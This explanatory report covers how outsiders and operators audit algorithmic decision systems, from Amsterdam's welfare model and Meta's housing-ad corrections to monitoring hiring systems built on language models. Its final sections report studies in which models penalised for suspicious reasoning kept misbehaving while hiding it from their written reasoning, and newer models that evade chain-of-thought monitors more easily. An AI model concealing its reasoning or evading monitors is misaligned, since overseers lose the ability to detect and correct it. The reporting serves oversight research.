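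A better design would have begun with a second shadow run, on applications from early 2023. The excess of flags would have shown up before the model affected anyone, and perhaps the new gaps as well. If the results were good enough to go on, the city could then have run the pilot like this:

1. A caseworker and the model each label every application, and neither label is visible to the other side.
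2. A lottery decides which of the two labels counts.
3. The employees who check flags don't know where a flag came from.
4. They also review, on paper only, the applications flagged by the label that lost the lottery, and a random sample of those that neither side flagged.
5. The city decides beforehand which groups and measures it will compare, and what result will end the pilot.

Suppose each side decided 800 of the 1,600 applications, the caseworkers flagged 56 and the model 96, and half of each side's flags were wrong. The model would then have wrongly flagged 6% of its applicants and the caseworkers 3.5% of theirs, a difference of 2.5 percentage points, plus or minus 2.1. That would be just enough evidence to establish that the model caused more needless investigations, but far too little to compare women with men, since the caseworkers would have made only 28 wrong flags. The paper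 reviews would roughly double the evidence without sending investigators to anyone's home, but testing reliably for bias would still require a longer trial.

The random sample in step 4 reveals what both sides miss. El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues (2023), in *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering*, advise selecting welfare recipients for re-examination in several ways, including at random, so that a model doesn't learn only from people selected earlier. Algorithm Audit, the Dutch organisation that published this advice, could use random samples from 2014 and 2017 when it examined a check on student grants. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) reports that the check's risk profile contributed to indirect discrimination.

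### The limits of the journalists' data

The journalists obtained the model and its documentation through a records request, but privacy law prevented the city from giving them individual applicants' data. They sent their tests to the city, which ran them and returned totals for each group. They saw no sign that anyone had altered the figures but couldn't check them against the original records.

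The city also could not recreate the original split between training and test data, and its new figures for the reweighted model differed from those in its bias report by more than rounding would explain. Lighthouse Reports considers the results substantively the same, but small discrepancies could matter when the gap being measured might itself be due to chance.

Totals for one characteristic at a time also can't show how the model treated groups defined by more than one, such as women with a migration background. Hans de Zwart, an informal adviser to the city, had warned before the pilot that reweighting by nationality might leave such groups unprotected.

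## What can outside reviewers and researchers find out?

The journalists who examined Smart Check had the model but not the applicants' data, so they depended on the city to run their tests. Many outsiders have neither the model nor the data. What outsiders can find out depends largely on how much the operator must disclose, which ranges from nothing to individual records.

### Test accounts and paired tests

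An outsider who gets no help from the operator can still use the system as a customer would. In a paired test, the tester submits two cases that differ in one respect, such as the applicant's first name, and compares the answers. A fixed scorecard always gives the same answer to the same inputs, so a single pair with different answers shows that the name affects the result. If staff take part in the decisions, or the system keeps changing, the tester needs many pairs.

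Suppose a tester sends a lender 400 pairs of loan enquiries, each with one in a man's name and one in a woman's. The lender encourages both to apply in 240 pairs and discourages both in 120. It encourages only the man in 28 pairs and only the woman in 12. If the lender ignored sex, a split at least as uneven as 28 to 12 would occur less than 2% of the time. Overall, the lender encourages 67% of the men and 63% of the women, a gap that chance could easily explain if these were 800 unrelated people. Pairing makes the gap easier to detect because it removes other differences between the applicants.

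A paired test doesn't show how many real applicants a difference in treatment affects, because the tester invented the cases. A full loan application requires a real identity, and using a made-up one may be fraud, so testers mostly use enquiries, price quotes and advertisements.

An operator that recognises a test can behave better until the test ends. Volkswagen did this with its diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Test accounts are fairly easy to spot if they are new and have no history. Testers can make the accounts look ordinary and spread the tests over several weeks, but they can't be sure that the operator hasn't noticed.

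### Scraping

Scraping means using a program to collect large numbers of web pages. Outside researchers can use it to find out what an operator shows the public, such as prices, search rankings or job advertisements, and how these change over time. It is of little use for studying decisions on loans or benefit claims, because nobody publishes them.

The operator can block a scraping program or show it different pages. Even if the operator does neither, a website that adapts its pages to each visitor may give misleading results, because the program sees only what a visitor with its location and browsing history would see. Platforms also use their terms of service against researchers. In August 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertisements. Volunteers had installed the researchers' browser extension, which copied the ads that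 appeared on their screens, and Facebook treated this as unauthorised scraping.

### Data from users, and a study of Uber drivers' pay

People can also ask for their own records and pass them on to researchers, who call this data donation. Data protection law in the EU and the UK gives people a right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. These records describe real decisions, unlike the results of a paired test.

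*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), by Reuben Binns and colleagues, used this right to study Uber in the UK. The researchers worked with drivers and trade union organisers and analysed 1.5 million trips that 258 drivers made before and after Uber introduced dynamic pricing, in which an algorithm varies the pay for each trip. Pay fell after the change and Uber kept a larger share of the fares. Drivers also spent more time waiting for jobs, their pay became harder to predict, and the differences between drivers grew.

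The study covers only 258 drivers, who chose to take part. Each contributed about 5,800 trips on average, so the figures for these drivers are precise, but they may not represent drivers in general. Suppose the new system lowered hourly pay by £3 for 60% of all drivers and raised it by £3 for the other 40%, an average loss of £0.60. If those who lost money were twice as likely to donate their data, they would make up 75% of the participants, and the average loss among participants would be £1.50, however many trips each driver contributed.

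Following the same drivers over time reduces the problem, because a driver who always earned less than others isn't mistaken for one whose pay fell. But the drivers who lost most may have quit before anyone could recruit them, which would make the change look smaller than it was. Other things also changed over the same period, including the number of drivers competing for trips. The study is good evidence of what happened to its participants, but weaker evidence of the average effect on all Uber drivers in the UK.

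An operator can distort donated data by leaving out fields, changing definitions between requests, or taking so long that participants give up. Uber drivers can check some of the figures against their bank statements, but not what passengers paid, which the researchers need to calculate Uber's share.

### Records requests

Freedom of information laws let people request documents from public bodies. These documents can reveal things that no test of the outputs would, such as a system's purpose, its contract, the results of internal tests and when officials learned of a problem. Sometimes people can obtain the model itself this way, as in Amsterdam. A researcher can then calculate its output for any hypothetical applicant, but can't tell from the model how many real applicants resemble each one.

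Freedom of information laws generally don't apply to private companies, and a public body may refuse to release parts of a document to protect a supplier's trade secrets. It can also send an outdated version or interpret the request narrowly. Officials who expect requests may avoid writing things down. In a lawsuit, a US court can order a private company to produce its internal documents, but few researchers are in a position to sue.

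### Aggregate reports: Meta's housing advertisements

An operator that won't release individual records may agree to give a reviewer totals. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, did this after the US government sued it over housing advertisements.

An advertiser may select an audience of equal numbers of men and women, but Meta's algorithms then predict who is likely to respond and show the ad mostly to those people. In June 2022, the Justice Department filed a complaint alleging discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex, disability, familial status and national origin (*United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)*). It accused Meta of deliberately classifying users by such characteristics and of running algorithms that affected groups differently. In the settlement, Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum, and agreed to build what it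 calls the Variance Reduction System (VRS).

#### How the system works

An impression is one showing of an ad to one user. For each group, the system compares two shares. The eligible ratio is the group's share of all the ad impressions, for any advertiser, that users in the ad's target audience received over the past 30 days. The delivery ratio is the group's share of the impressions of this particular ad. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula:

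variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

The sum runs over the groups. If the eligible audience is 50% men and 50% women, and men receive 40% of the ad's impressions and women 60%, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. This is roughly the share of impressions that would have to move from one group to another to match the eligible audience, here one in ten. It is different from the variance used in statistics.

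Meta uses the sex that users report and estimates their race from surname and address. The race formula has four groups: African American, Hispanic, white and everyone else.

The eligible ratio depends on how many people are in each group and how many ads they see. If an audience contains 500 men and 500 women, but each woman sees twice as many ads as each man, the eligible ratio is one-third men to two-thirds women. An ad shown to men and women in exactly that ratio would have a variance of zero.

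The system corrects an ad's audience by changing its bids. Each time a user is about to see an ad, Meta holds an automatic auction among the advertisers who want to reach that user, and ranks the ads by this formula:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that the user will take the action the advertiser wants, such as clicking. Suppose a housing ad has a bid of $2, an action rate of 0.03 and a quality score of 0.01. Its total value is 2 × 0.03 + 0.01, or 0.07, and it loses to an ad worth 0.08. If the housing ad has reached too few men, VRS might multiply its bid by 1.25 for a user who would probably reduce the variance. The ad's total value then rises to 0.085, and it wins. VRS can also lower bids to slow delivery to a group that has received too many impressions.

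The component that makes these adjustments uses a numerical summary of the user and the ad's latest variance to predict whether a higher or lower bid would help. It doesn't receive the user's sex or race. Advertisers can't see the adjustments, because Meta normally bids for them and doesn't report individual bids.

The settlement sets targets for coverage, which is the percentage of housing ads whose variance stays within a limit. The main targets, announced by the Justice Department in January 2023, required a variance of at most 10% for 91.7% of ads by sex and 81.0% by estimated race. Guidehouse, the consulting firm that reviewed Meta's compliance, first checked the system against lower interim targets. These are the figures for ads with more than 1,000 impressions:

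| Ads with a variance of 10% or less | Sex | Estimated race |
|---|---|---|
| Interim target | 82.6% | 72.2% |
| Guidehouse's first report (June 2023) | 89.7% | 77.2% |
| Final target | 91.7% | 81.0% |
| March 2024 report | 94.8% | 82.3% |
| October 2024 report | 95.1% | 85.5% |

There are separate targets for a variance of at most 5%, and for all ads with at least 300 impressions. Meta met those too.

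#### What Guidehouse could check

Meta proposed Guidehouse as the reviewer and paid it, with the Justice Department's consent. Every four months, Meta sent Guidehouse a table listing, for each housing ad, the impressions for each group and the variance Meta had calculated. Guidehouse recalculated the variances and the coverage from these totals for its *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), and its results matched Meta's for every target.

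That result rules out arithmetic mistakes, and also the possibility that Meta made up a coverage figure without changing the table. It doesn't establish that the impressions in the table are correct. If an ad went 40% to men and 60% to women, but a fault caused the table to show 45% and 55%, Meta and Guidehouse would both calculate a variance of 0.05.

Guidehouse did look at how Meta produces the totals, but it used artificial data because individual records from the reporting period were not available. This was partly due to a privacy measure, as Meta doesn't keep users' race in its user database, even as an estimate. Guidehouse's March 2024 report explains that questions about the test results still led Meta to discover a fault in the live system, which estimates the eligible ratio from a sample of users. Meta expected at least 99.9% of samples to reach three quarters of the requested size,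 but only 89.8% did in the last five weeks of 2023.

Guidehouse concluded that the fault could not have changed the verdict, because more than 99.7% of samples had at least 385 users and Meta had beaten its targets by more than the possible error. But a sample of 385 users has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, as large as the stricter variance limit. A sample of the requested 6,000 users would reduce the margin to 1.3 points. Guidehouse may well be right about the total, but that doesn't mean each ad's variance was accurate.

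The estimates of race are a larger source of uncertainty. Guidehouse found that coverage depends on how sure Meta has to be before it assigns a user to a group. It accepted Meta's threshold of 50% as consistent with common practice, but that doesn't show that the estimates are accurate. Random errors in assigning users to groups make differences between the groups look smaller, as described earlier. If there were two groups and 20% of each were assigned to the other, an ad with a true variance of 0.15 would appear to have a variance of 0.09 and pass.

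Guidehouse also received no information about what the ads cost, and it ran no test ads of its own. According to the Justice Department, Meta had to supply any information needed to verify compliance with the agreed metrics, and the court could settle disputes about this information. That is a strong formal right, but the metrics did not include costs or the number of people who saw an ad.

#### The paired advertisements

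Imana and colleagues filled some of these gaps without Meta's help, using only the tools that any advertiser has. They ran the same ad twice, with and without VRS. As far as they could tell from public statements, labelling an ad as housing switches VRS on. Leaving the label off a real housing ad would have broken Meta's rules, so they added it to other ads instead.

The researchers used six ads: one for a hair product, one for golf, two for universities, one for insurance and one for financial services. They expected the hair ad to go mostly to black women and the golf ad mostly to white men. They tested each ad separately for race and sex, with three audiences per test, which makes 36 pairs of ads. Each ad ran for 24 hours and received at least 1,100 impressions. The budget was $20 per ad, so all 72 cost no more than $1,440.

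The researchers built the audiences from public voter records in North Carolina, which list race and sex. Each audience had 30,000 people, with equal numbers of black men, black women, white men and white women. Meta doesn't tell advertisers the race of the people who see an ad, but it reports their location, so the researchers arranged the audiences so that they could infer race from location.

| | Without VRS | With VRS |
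|---|---|---|
| Race: variance of 10% or less | 0 of 18 ads | 18 of 18 |
| Race: variance below 5% | 0 of 18 ads | 15 of 18 |
| Black share of the hair ad's impressions | 60–65% | 43–44% |

For sex, variance was already below 5% in 15 of 18 ads without VRS, so there was less to correct.

The system therefore did what the settlement asked. But it also reduced an ad's reach by an average of 9.8%, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12.0%. In four of the six tests of the hair ad, VRS made delivery more equal by showing the ad to fewer people in both groups (black and white people, or women and men), which critics call levelling down.

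The variance results are partly circular. The researchers couldn't see Meta's eligible ratios, so they estimated them by averaging the delivery ratios of the ads with VRS. Ads with VRS will naturally be close to their own average. But the fall in the hair ad's black share and the figures for reach and cost don't depend on that estimate.

The two copies of each ad also had to go to different audiences so they wouldn't bid against each other. Other advertisers may have competed harder for one audience than for the other. Repeating each test three times reduces that risk but doesn't remove it. None of the ads was for housing, and a property company that spends $50,000 might get different results than a $20 test did. The researchers also corrected an error in their published figures for men, but say it doesn't affect their conclusions.

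The researchers also ran a smaller test of employment and credit ads, to which Meta had voluntarily extended VRS. When they labelled the hair ad as an employment or credit ad, 55–60% of its impressions still went to black users, and its variance stayed above 10%. The test used only one ad and three audiences, but it suggests that the voluntary version is weaker. Meta has no legal targets to meet for these ads, and a reviewer who checked only housing ads would have missed this weakness.

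#### Why counting impressions hides the cost

Variance is calculated from shares of impressions, so a person who sees an ad five times is counted five times. In an extreme example from Imana and colleagues, an algorithm shows an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman. Half the impressions go to women, so if the eligible audience is also half women, the variance is zero.

In a less extreme case, a $20 ad might produce these results:

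| | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 600 impressions, 400 people | 750 impressions, 380 people |
| Women | 900 impressions, 600 people | 750 impressions, 520 people |
| Variance | 0.1 | 0 |
| People reached | 1,000 | 900 |
| Cost per 1,000 people | $20.00 | $22.22 |

These numbers are invented, but the changes in reach and cost are close to the averages in the experiments. A reviewer who received only the impressions would see 1,500 in each column and a variance that fell to zero, but not that fewer men and fewer women had heard about the flat.

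Coverage has a similar weakness because it counts an ad with a million impressions the same as one with a thousand. Imana and colleagues illustrated this with a public archive of about 33,000 political ads, which received 1.3 billion impressions in total. The race target lets 19% of ads exceed the limit. If those were the largest 19% in the archive, they would account for 79% of its impressions. There is no evidence that Meta exempted its largest housing ads, and Guidehouse could have checked, since its table included the impressions for each ad.

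The researchers also compared VRS with a simpler approach, splitting the $20 into four $5 campaigns aimed separately at black men, black women, white men and white women. In most of 36 comparisons, this reached more people in each group than VRS did, at a lower cost per person. The experiment shows that more equal delivery doesn't require the extra cost of VRS. Advertisers couldn't do this themselves for housing, because the settlement bars Meta from offering them targeting by protected characteristics, but Meta might be able to do it for them.

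#### How Meta and the Justice Department saw it

The Justice Department called the settlement "groundbreaking" and concluded that VRS would substantially reduce the differences between eligible and actual audiences. Austin (2023), then a Meta vice president, gives the company's view in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*. He presents VRS as a way to distribute ads more fairly while protecting users' privacy, and says Meta could not wait for the industry to agree on an approach.

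Guidehouse's figures and the paired ads both support their narrower claim that the differences would shrink, although Guidehouse depended on Meta's data and the researchers did not. The main disagreement is about how to measure fair delivery. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, published by the US non-profit Upturn, argues that the measure should be the number of different people an ad reaches. She also points out that VRS covers only race and sex, whereas the complaint alleged discrimination on seven grounds.

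The reach criterion seems better for housing ads. Someone looking for a flat gains more from seeing an ad once than another person does from seeing it a fifth time. Meta already reports reach to advertisers, so adding reach and cost to the reviewer's table would have been a small change.

#### After June 2026

Court oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026, but neither Meta nor the Justice Department seems to have announced whether the system is still running. The department's case page, last updated in January 2025, lists no reviewer's report later than December 2024. The latest update on Meta's page about VRS is from December 2023.

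Meta's *Introducing Graph API v26 and Marketing API v26* (2026), a notice to software developers, announces a change to an audience setting for housing, employment and financial ads from 29 July 2026. Meta therefore still has special rules for these ads, but the setting concerns the audience an advertiser selects, and the change doesn't show whether Meta corrects the ads' delivery afterwards.

Researchers could repeat the paired ads to check whether VRS still works as before. If delivery of the copy with the housing label became as skewed as delivery of the copy without it, Meta would probably have switched VRS off or weakened it. Guidehouse's method would work for this only if Meta kept sending the table.

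### Direct access to data

An outsider with individual records can calculate measures that nobody thought of when the monitoring began. A researcher with Meta's delivery records could count people instead of impressions, or look separately at older black women. A researcher with a lender's records could compare predictions with defaults, though the selective labels problem would remain.

Even then, the operator usually prepares the data. In September 2021, the *New York Times* reported that a data set Facebook had given to researchers left out about half of its US users. Facebook said this was a mistake. A researcher had noticed that the figures didn't match another report Facebook had published, so it helps to have a second source. An operator can also change the system during a study, or grant access only if it can review the results before publication. The best protection is for outsiders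 to write the query themselves and run it on the live database, which requires strict privacy controls because they could see people's personal records.

A newer settlement with Meta promises broader access than Guidehouse had. In August 2026, Meta settled a lawsuit by US states over harm to children on its platforms. NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) reports that Meta's independent auditor will have "expansive access to information and resources" and the right to communicate with the states' attorneys general. Hunton's *Court Approves Meta Settlement With 29 States Over Alleged Harms to Children* (2026) reports that Meta and a committee of states will choose the auditor together, and that the auditor must publish summaries of its reports. How much the auditor can find out will depend on whether its access includes raw data and the right to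 run tests.

#### What European law gives researchers

In the EU, Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal route to platform data that doesn't depend on a settlement. It applies to platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, meaning they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Facebook and Instagram are among them.

The article gives researchers two kinds of access. Platforms must let qualifying researchers use data already public on their sites, such as posts and the number of reactions to them. Since 29 October 2025, researchers have also been able to apply for data that isn't public. A national regulator, normally the one in the country where the platform has its European base, decides whether to approve them and their project. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests,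 disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge.

The project must study systemic risks in the EU or what platforms do to reduce them. Discrimination can qualify, because these risks include harm to fundamental rights. A researcher could therefore ask Meta how many men and women in France each job ad reached, information that Guidehouse's table lacked. But the researcher couldn't use the law just to check whether Meta was complying with a US settlement.

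A platform has 15 days to ask the regulator to change a request, on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that access would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must propose an alternative. Requiring one is better than allowing a flat refusal, but the platform still knows more than the regulator about what data it holds and which substitute would reveal less.

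Researchers can also wait a long time for data they have a right to. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too burdensome for researchers to obtain even public data. In December 2025, it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to such data.

The law also leaves out most of the systems that make decisions about individuals. Banks, hospitals and benefits agencies are not very large online platforms, so Article 40 gives researchers no right to their data. A researcher who wants to study a bank's refusals still has to persuade the bank to share its data, collect records from applicants or send test enquiries.

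## How are decision systems built on language models monitored?

An employer that screens job applications with a language model has only partial access to its own system. A language model is software trained on large amounts of text to continue or answer the text it receives, and many employers rent one from a supplier. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical arrangement. Software extracts the text of the CV and the job description, converts it into numbers it can compare, scores the applicants and ranks them for a shortlist. A recruiter makes the final decision. The company that assembles these parts may not get the technical information it needs from the model's supplier, and the employer is one step further from that supplier.

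A decision system built on a language model differs from a scorecard in ways that matter for monitoring. Its inputs and outputs are free text, so the drift tests described earlier work only after someone has turned the text into numbers, such as the length of a CV or the share of rejections that mention missing experience. The same application can get different answers if it is submitted twice, and the supplier can change the model without telling anyone. Some systems are agents that take many steps, such as opening an applicant's portfolio or searching a database, before they make a recommendation.

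### The same application, different answers

A language model can give different answers to the same input even at the setting that should remove randomness. One reason is that the supplier's computers process many requests together, and the rounding in their arithmetic depends on how those requests are grouped.

Suppose a system would shortlist a borderline applicant in 12 of 20 runs. Any two runs would then disagree 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). If she complains about a rejection, the employer can't find out what happened by running her application again, so the decision record has to include the original answer. Ojewale and colleagues also recommend that the operator keep every version of the standing instructions, the reference material the model can look up, and the definitions of its tools.

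Monitoring can also reveal less when a model is asked for a decision instead of a score. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four models on 210 synthetic CVs for 14 jobs in India, with 20 runs per CV. For a software engineering job, one model, MiniMax-M3, gave the basic CV an average score of 72.0 out of 100. The average fell to 59.5 when the researchers removed three required qualifications. But when they asked the model to answer only "shortlist" or "reject", it shortlisted both versions every time. An employer that logged only those answers would see no difference between a qualified applicant and one who lacked three requirements.

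Wording and layout can also change the result. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) wrote CVs for 102 invented applicants, then rewrote each one in four ways without changing the qualifications. They scored each CV separately and compared pairs of applicants for the same job. Rewriting changed the result in 29.6% of comparisons with Llama-3.1-8B, the model that best identified the stronger applicant, and in 41.4% with Mistral-7B.

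Those figures probably overstate the problem for a current hiring system, because the models are small and date from 2024, and a change from a tie to a one-point lead counts as a changed result. But in a closer analysis of one model, the most disruptive rewrite imitated the errors that software makes when it extracts text from a document. An employer that updates its PDF reader could therefore change its shortlists even if the model stays the same.

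### Repeating fixed test cases

The most direct check is to submit the same set of applications every week. Suppose an employer resubmits 200 applications, and in a normal week 8 get a different answer from their usual one. If 16 or more get a different answer, the employer should investigate, because chance would produce that many in fewer than 1% of weeks.

The choice of cases determines what the test can detect. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) reports that models have most trouble with applicants whose qualifications are similar, so a set of only excellent and hopeless applications would miss many errors. The employer can also include the same CV in two layouts, or show the model two applicants in both orders. In the tests by Roy and colleagues, two of the four models chose the stronger of two CVs less than half the time when it came first.

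A weekly test can also include CVs that differ only in the applicant's name, as in the paired tests described in the previous section. Roy and colleagues found no statistically significant link between the caste associations of surnames and the models' scores. Some individual pairs had large gaps, such as scores of 55 and 78, but the researchers looked for these after seeing the results. Results from a handful of pairs in a weekly test would be just as hard to interpret.

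Fixed cases are especially useful when the supplier replaces the model, because the same score can mean something different under the new one. Roy and colleagues looked for the score that best separated each model's own "shortlist" and "reject" answers. It was 53 for MiniMax-M3, 56 for Nemotron-3-Ultra, and 73 for both DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-OSS-120B. If an employer interviewed everyone above 60 and its supplier switched from MiniMax to DeepSeek, a candidate scoring 65 would still get an interview, but the score would now indicate a probable "reject" instead of a fairly clear "shortlist". DeepSeek's scores matched its answers only loosely, so a cut-off of 73 would be only a rough replacement.

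### Has the supplier changed the model?

Submitting two hundred full applications every hour costs too much, but a model can change between weekly tests. Some changes are accidental, as in 2025, when faults in Anthropic's infrastructure went undetected for weeks and, at the worst point, degraded the answers to 16% of requests to one of its models.

Cheaper tests check only whether the model has changed, without testing its hiring decisions. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after calculating a probability for every possible token. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the letter "x", ask for one token, and record the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary slightly between requests, so the test compares averages over several requests. But only 23% of the services the researchers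 tried on a large marketplace disclosed these probabilities.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method from the same group that uses only the text of the answer. For a few short prompts, two tokens are tied as the most probable, and the model returns sometimes one and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the model tends to break the tie, and the model then always gives the same answer. The tester finds such prompts by sending random ones three times each and keeping those that produce more than one answer. The tester then samples the chosen prompts 50 times for a baseline and sends each of them three times for each later check.

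With one evenly tied prompt, three answers would all match 25% of the time even if nothing had changed. With five such prompts, the chance of this happening on all of them is 1 in 1,024. An hourly test would still raise eight or nine false alarms a year, so it makes sense to wait to see whether the result persists.

The table compares the methods by AUROC, which here means the chance that a test scores a changed model higher than an unchanged one.

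| Test | AUROC | Cost of hourly testing for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of one token (2025) | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions (2025) | 0.878 | $332 |
| Comparison of longer answers to 25 prompts (2025) | 0.670 | $146 |
| Tied prompts (2026) | 0.90 | $2.20 |

The researchers obtained these figures by making small changes to models they could run themselves, such as by training them further on a few conversations or deleting some of their internal values. The 2026 test used more models and a wider range of changes, so its result isn't strictly comparable with the others. All the models were much smaller than the leading commercial ones. Operators also can't tell from an AUROC how many false alarms to expect.

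In live use, the 2025 method, using a deliberately strict threshold, found 37 suspected changes in 189 services over more than four months. Two suppliers declined to give details, two didn't reply, and nobody confirmed a change. The 2026 method found lasting changes in 8 of 53 services within 23 days. One change matched a public notice from the supplier, which had redirected requests for an old model to an entirely different one.

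*You've Changed* (2025) describes a method that compares longer samples of text and can also detect when a service that mixes answers from several models changes the proportions. None of these tests shows whether the change affected hiring, so the best response to an alarm is to run the 200 applications immediately.

### A second model as judge

Fixed test cases can't cover everything that real applicants write. An employer can also have a second language model review live decisions, for example by asking it whether the CV supports each reason for a rejection. This is much cheaper than having a recruiter do it, but the second model makes mistakes too.

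*AutoScreen-FW* (2026) had three models judge the same CVs, and their final judgements differed for 39% of the CVs. The choice of judge can therefore have a large effect on the measured error rate. The disagreement doesn't show which judge was right, or whether any was.

Suppose a judge catches 80% of faulty decisions and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. If 5% of decisions are faulty, it flags 13.5% of all decisions (0.8 × 5% + 0.1 × 95%). If the share of faulty decisions doubles to 10%, it flags 17%. A recruiter who looked only at the flagged share might underestimate the increase in faulty decisions.

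The employer can estimate the true share of faulty decisions from the share the judge flags, as a lender can with its default rate. It first has to measure how often the judge flags sound decisions and how often it passes faulty ones, so recruiters need to check a random sample of decisions, including some that the judge passed. Small errors in these two rates can change the estimate a lot. If the judge really flags 12% of sound decisions instead of 10%, a flagged share of 13.5% means that only about 2% of decisions are faulty. The judge may also change when its own supplier updates it, and the employer can detect this by testing it on the old cases with agreed answers described earlier.

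### Classifiers and rare harms

A classifier is a model that sorts text into categories. It can check a system's inputs, flagging CVs that are unreadable or in a language nobody tested the system on, and its outputs, flagging a rejection that mentions an applicant's pregnancy. Some classifiers are small enough to check every case, whereas an employer might send only a sample to a judge.

The difficulty with rare harms is that even an accurate classifier raises mostly false alarms. Suppose 1 decision in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches 95% of harmful decisions and wrongly flags 1% of the others. A supplier that processes a million decisions for its customers would get these results:

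| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms, about 1 in 100, flag a harmful decision. If a reviewer spends two minutes on each alarm, the supplier pays for 336 hours of work, or about three and a half hours for every harmful decision found. An employer with 20,000 applications a year would get around 200 false alarms and two correct ones, so alarm fatigue would be likely.

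A stricter threshold reduces false alarms. If the classifier wrongly flagged only 0.01% of harmless decisions and still caught 70% of harmful ones, about 41% of its alarms would be correct, but it would miss 30 harmful decisions instead of 5. The alarms could also be sent to a second classifier. If it had the same accuracy as the first and made unrelated mistakes, it would leave 90 correct alarms and 100 false ones. But two language models are likely to misclassify some of the same sentences, so the real improvement would be smaller.

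It is also hard to prove that a false alarm rate is low enough. A classifier that raises no false alarms in a test on 3,000 harmless cases could still have a rate of 0.1%, which would mean a thousand false alarms in a million decisions. If the harmless cases in the test are easier to classify than those in real use, the test will also make the classifier look better than it is.

### What an agent did along the way

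An agent's final answer can look reasonable even if an earlier step failed. Suppose an agent tries to open a designer's online portfolio, the website doesn't respond, and the agent rejects her because it found "no evidence of design work". A judge that reads only the CV and the rejection might agree with the decision, but the record of the agent's actions would include the failed request.

Small error rates also add up over many steps. If an agent takes 12 steps for each application and each step has an independent 1% chance of going wrong, about 11% of applications will have at least one error.

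Some checks on action records are simple rules. The employer can require the agent to open every attachment before it makes a recommendation, forbid it to search for applicants on social media, and raise an alarm if it uses a tool that isn't on a list. Such rules produce few false alarms, but each covers only a problem that somebody thought of. The employer can also compare each sequence of actions with the usual ones. An agent that normally takes about 12 steps and suddenly takes 3 may be skipping the references. It may also have found a faster route, or the applicants may have stopped attaching references, so someone has to check the cause.

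As with a scorecard, the records have to state which version handled each case. In an example from Ojewale and colleagues, a bank releases an updated assistant to only some of its customers. Two customers could then use different versions on the same day, so the date of a complaint wouldn't show which version was responsible.

### Written reasoning

Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. A second model can read these steps and flag, for instance, a comment about an applicant's age. In March 2025, The Decoder's *Suppressing AI's bad thoughts just teaches it to scheme in private* reported on an OpenAI study in which a monitor was better at detecting bad behaviour when it could read a model's reasoning as well as its actions. But when the researchers penalised a model in training for suspicious reasoning, the bad behaviour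 continued and no longer showed in the reasoning.

Written reasoning is therefore an incomplete guide to what a model does, and it may be getting less complete. OpenAI uses "monitorability" to mean the extent to which a model's reasoning contains evidence of its misbehaviour (*Astra is hard to monitor*). In September 2026, the company reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, then its newest model, compared with earlier ones (The Stack, *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*). At a briefing on launch day, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that understanding exactly what models can do gets harder as they become more capable (Bensinger, 2026, *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*).

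OpenAI measured how often a model changes its written reasoning when told to. In a test with more than 13,000 tasks, Astra did so in 60.9% of cases with reasoning of medium length, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol (Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*). The more a model can control its reasoning, the less a monitor can rely on that reasoning. OpenAI cautions that its findings on evasion come largely from tests in which it told the model to avoid monitoring, and says Astra is less likely than its predecessor to break safety and security restrictions overall.

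That second claim is hard to check. Financial Express reports that Astra produced about half as many serious flags as its predecessor in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, but the count alone can't show whether the model behaved better or the monitor detected less. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, is even better at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests.

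Employers have reason to be careful with a model's stated reasons even if they don't suspect it of hiding anything. Roy and colleagues asked models to mark each qualification as present, absent or unclear. When the researchers had removed required qualifications, the models' detection rate ranged from 26% for MiniMax-M3 to 87% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A recruiter who trusted the models' lists would often have believed that an applicant met requirements she didn't meet. Comparing the stated reasons with the CV would catch this error, but it wouldn't reveal whether those reasons led to the decision. Some services don't show customers the model's reasoning.

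### Internal activations

A model's activations are the numbers it calculates internally while it processes text. To monitor them, researchers run the model on labelled examples, such as rejections that depend on an applicant's age and rejections that don't. They then train a simple classifier, called a probe, to distinguish the two using the activations. In live use, the probe scores each new case with little extra computation because the model has already produced the activations.

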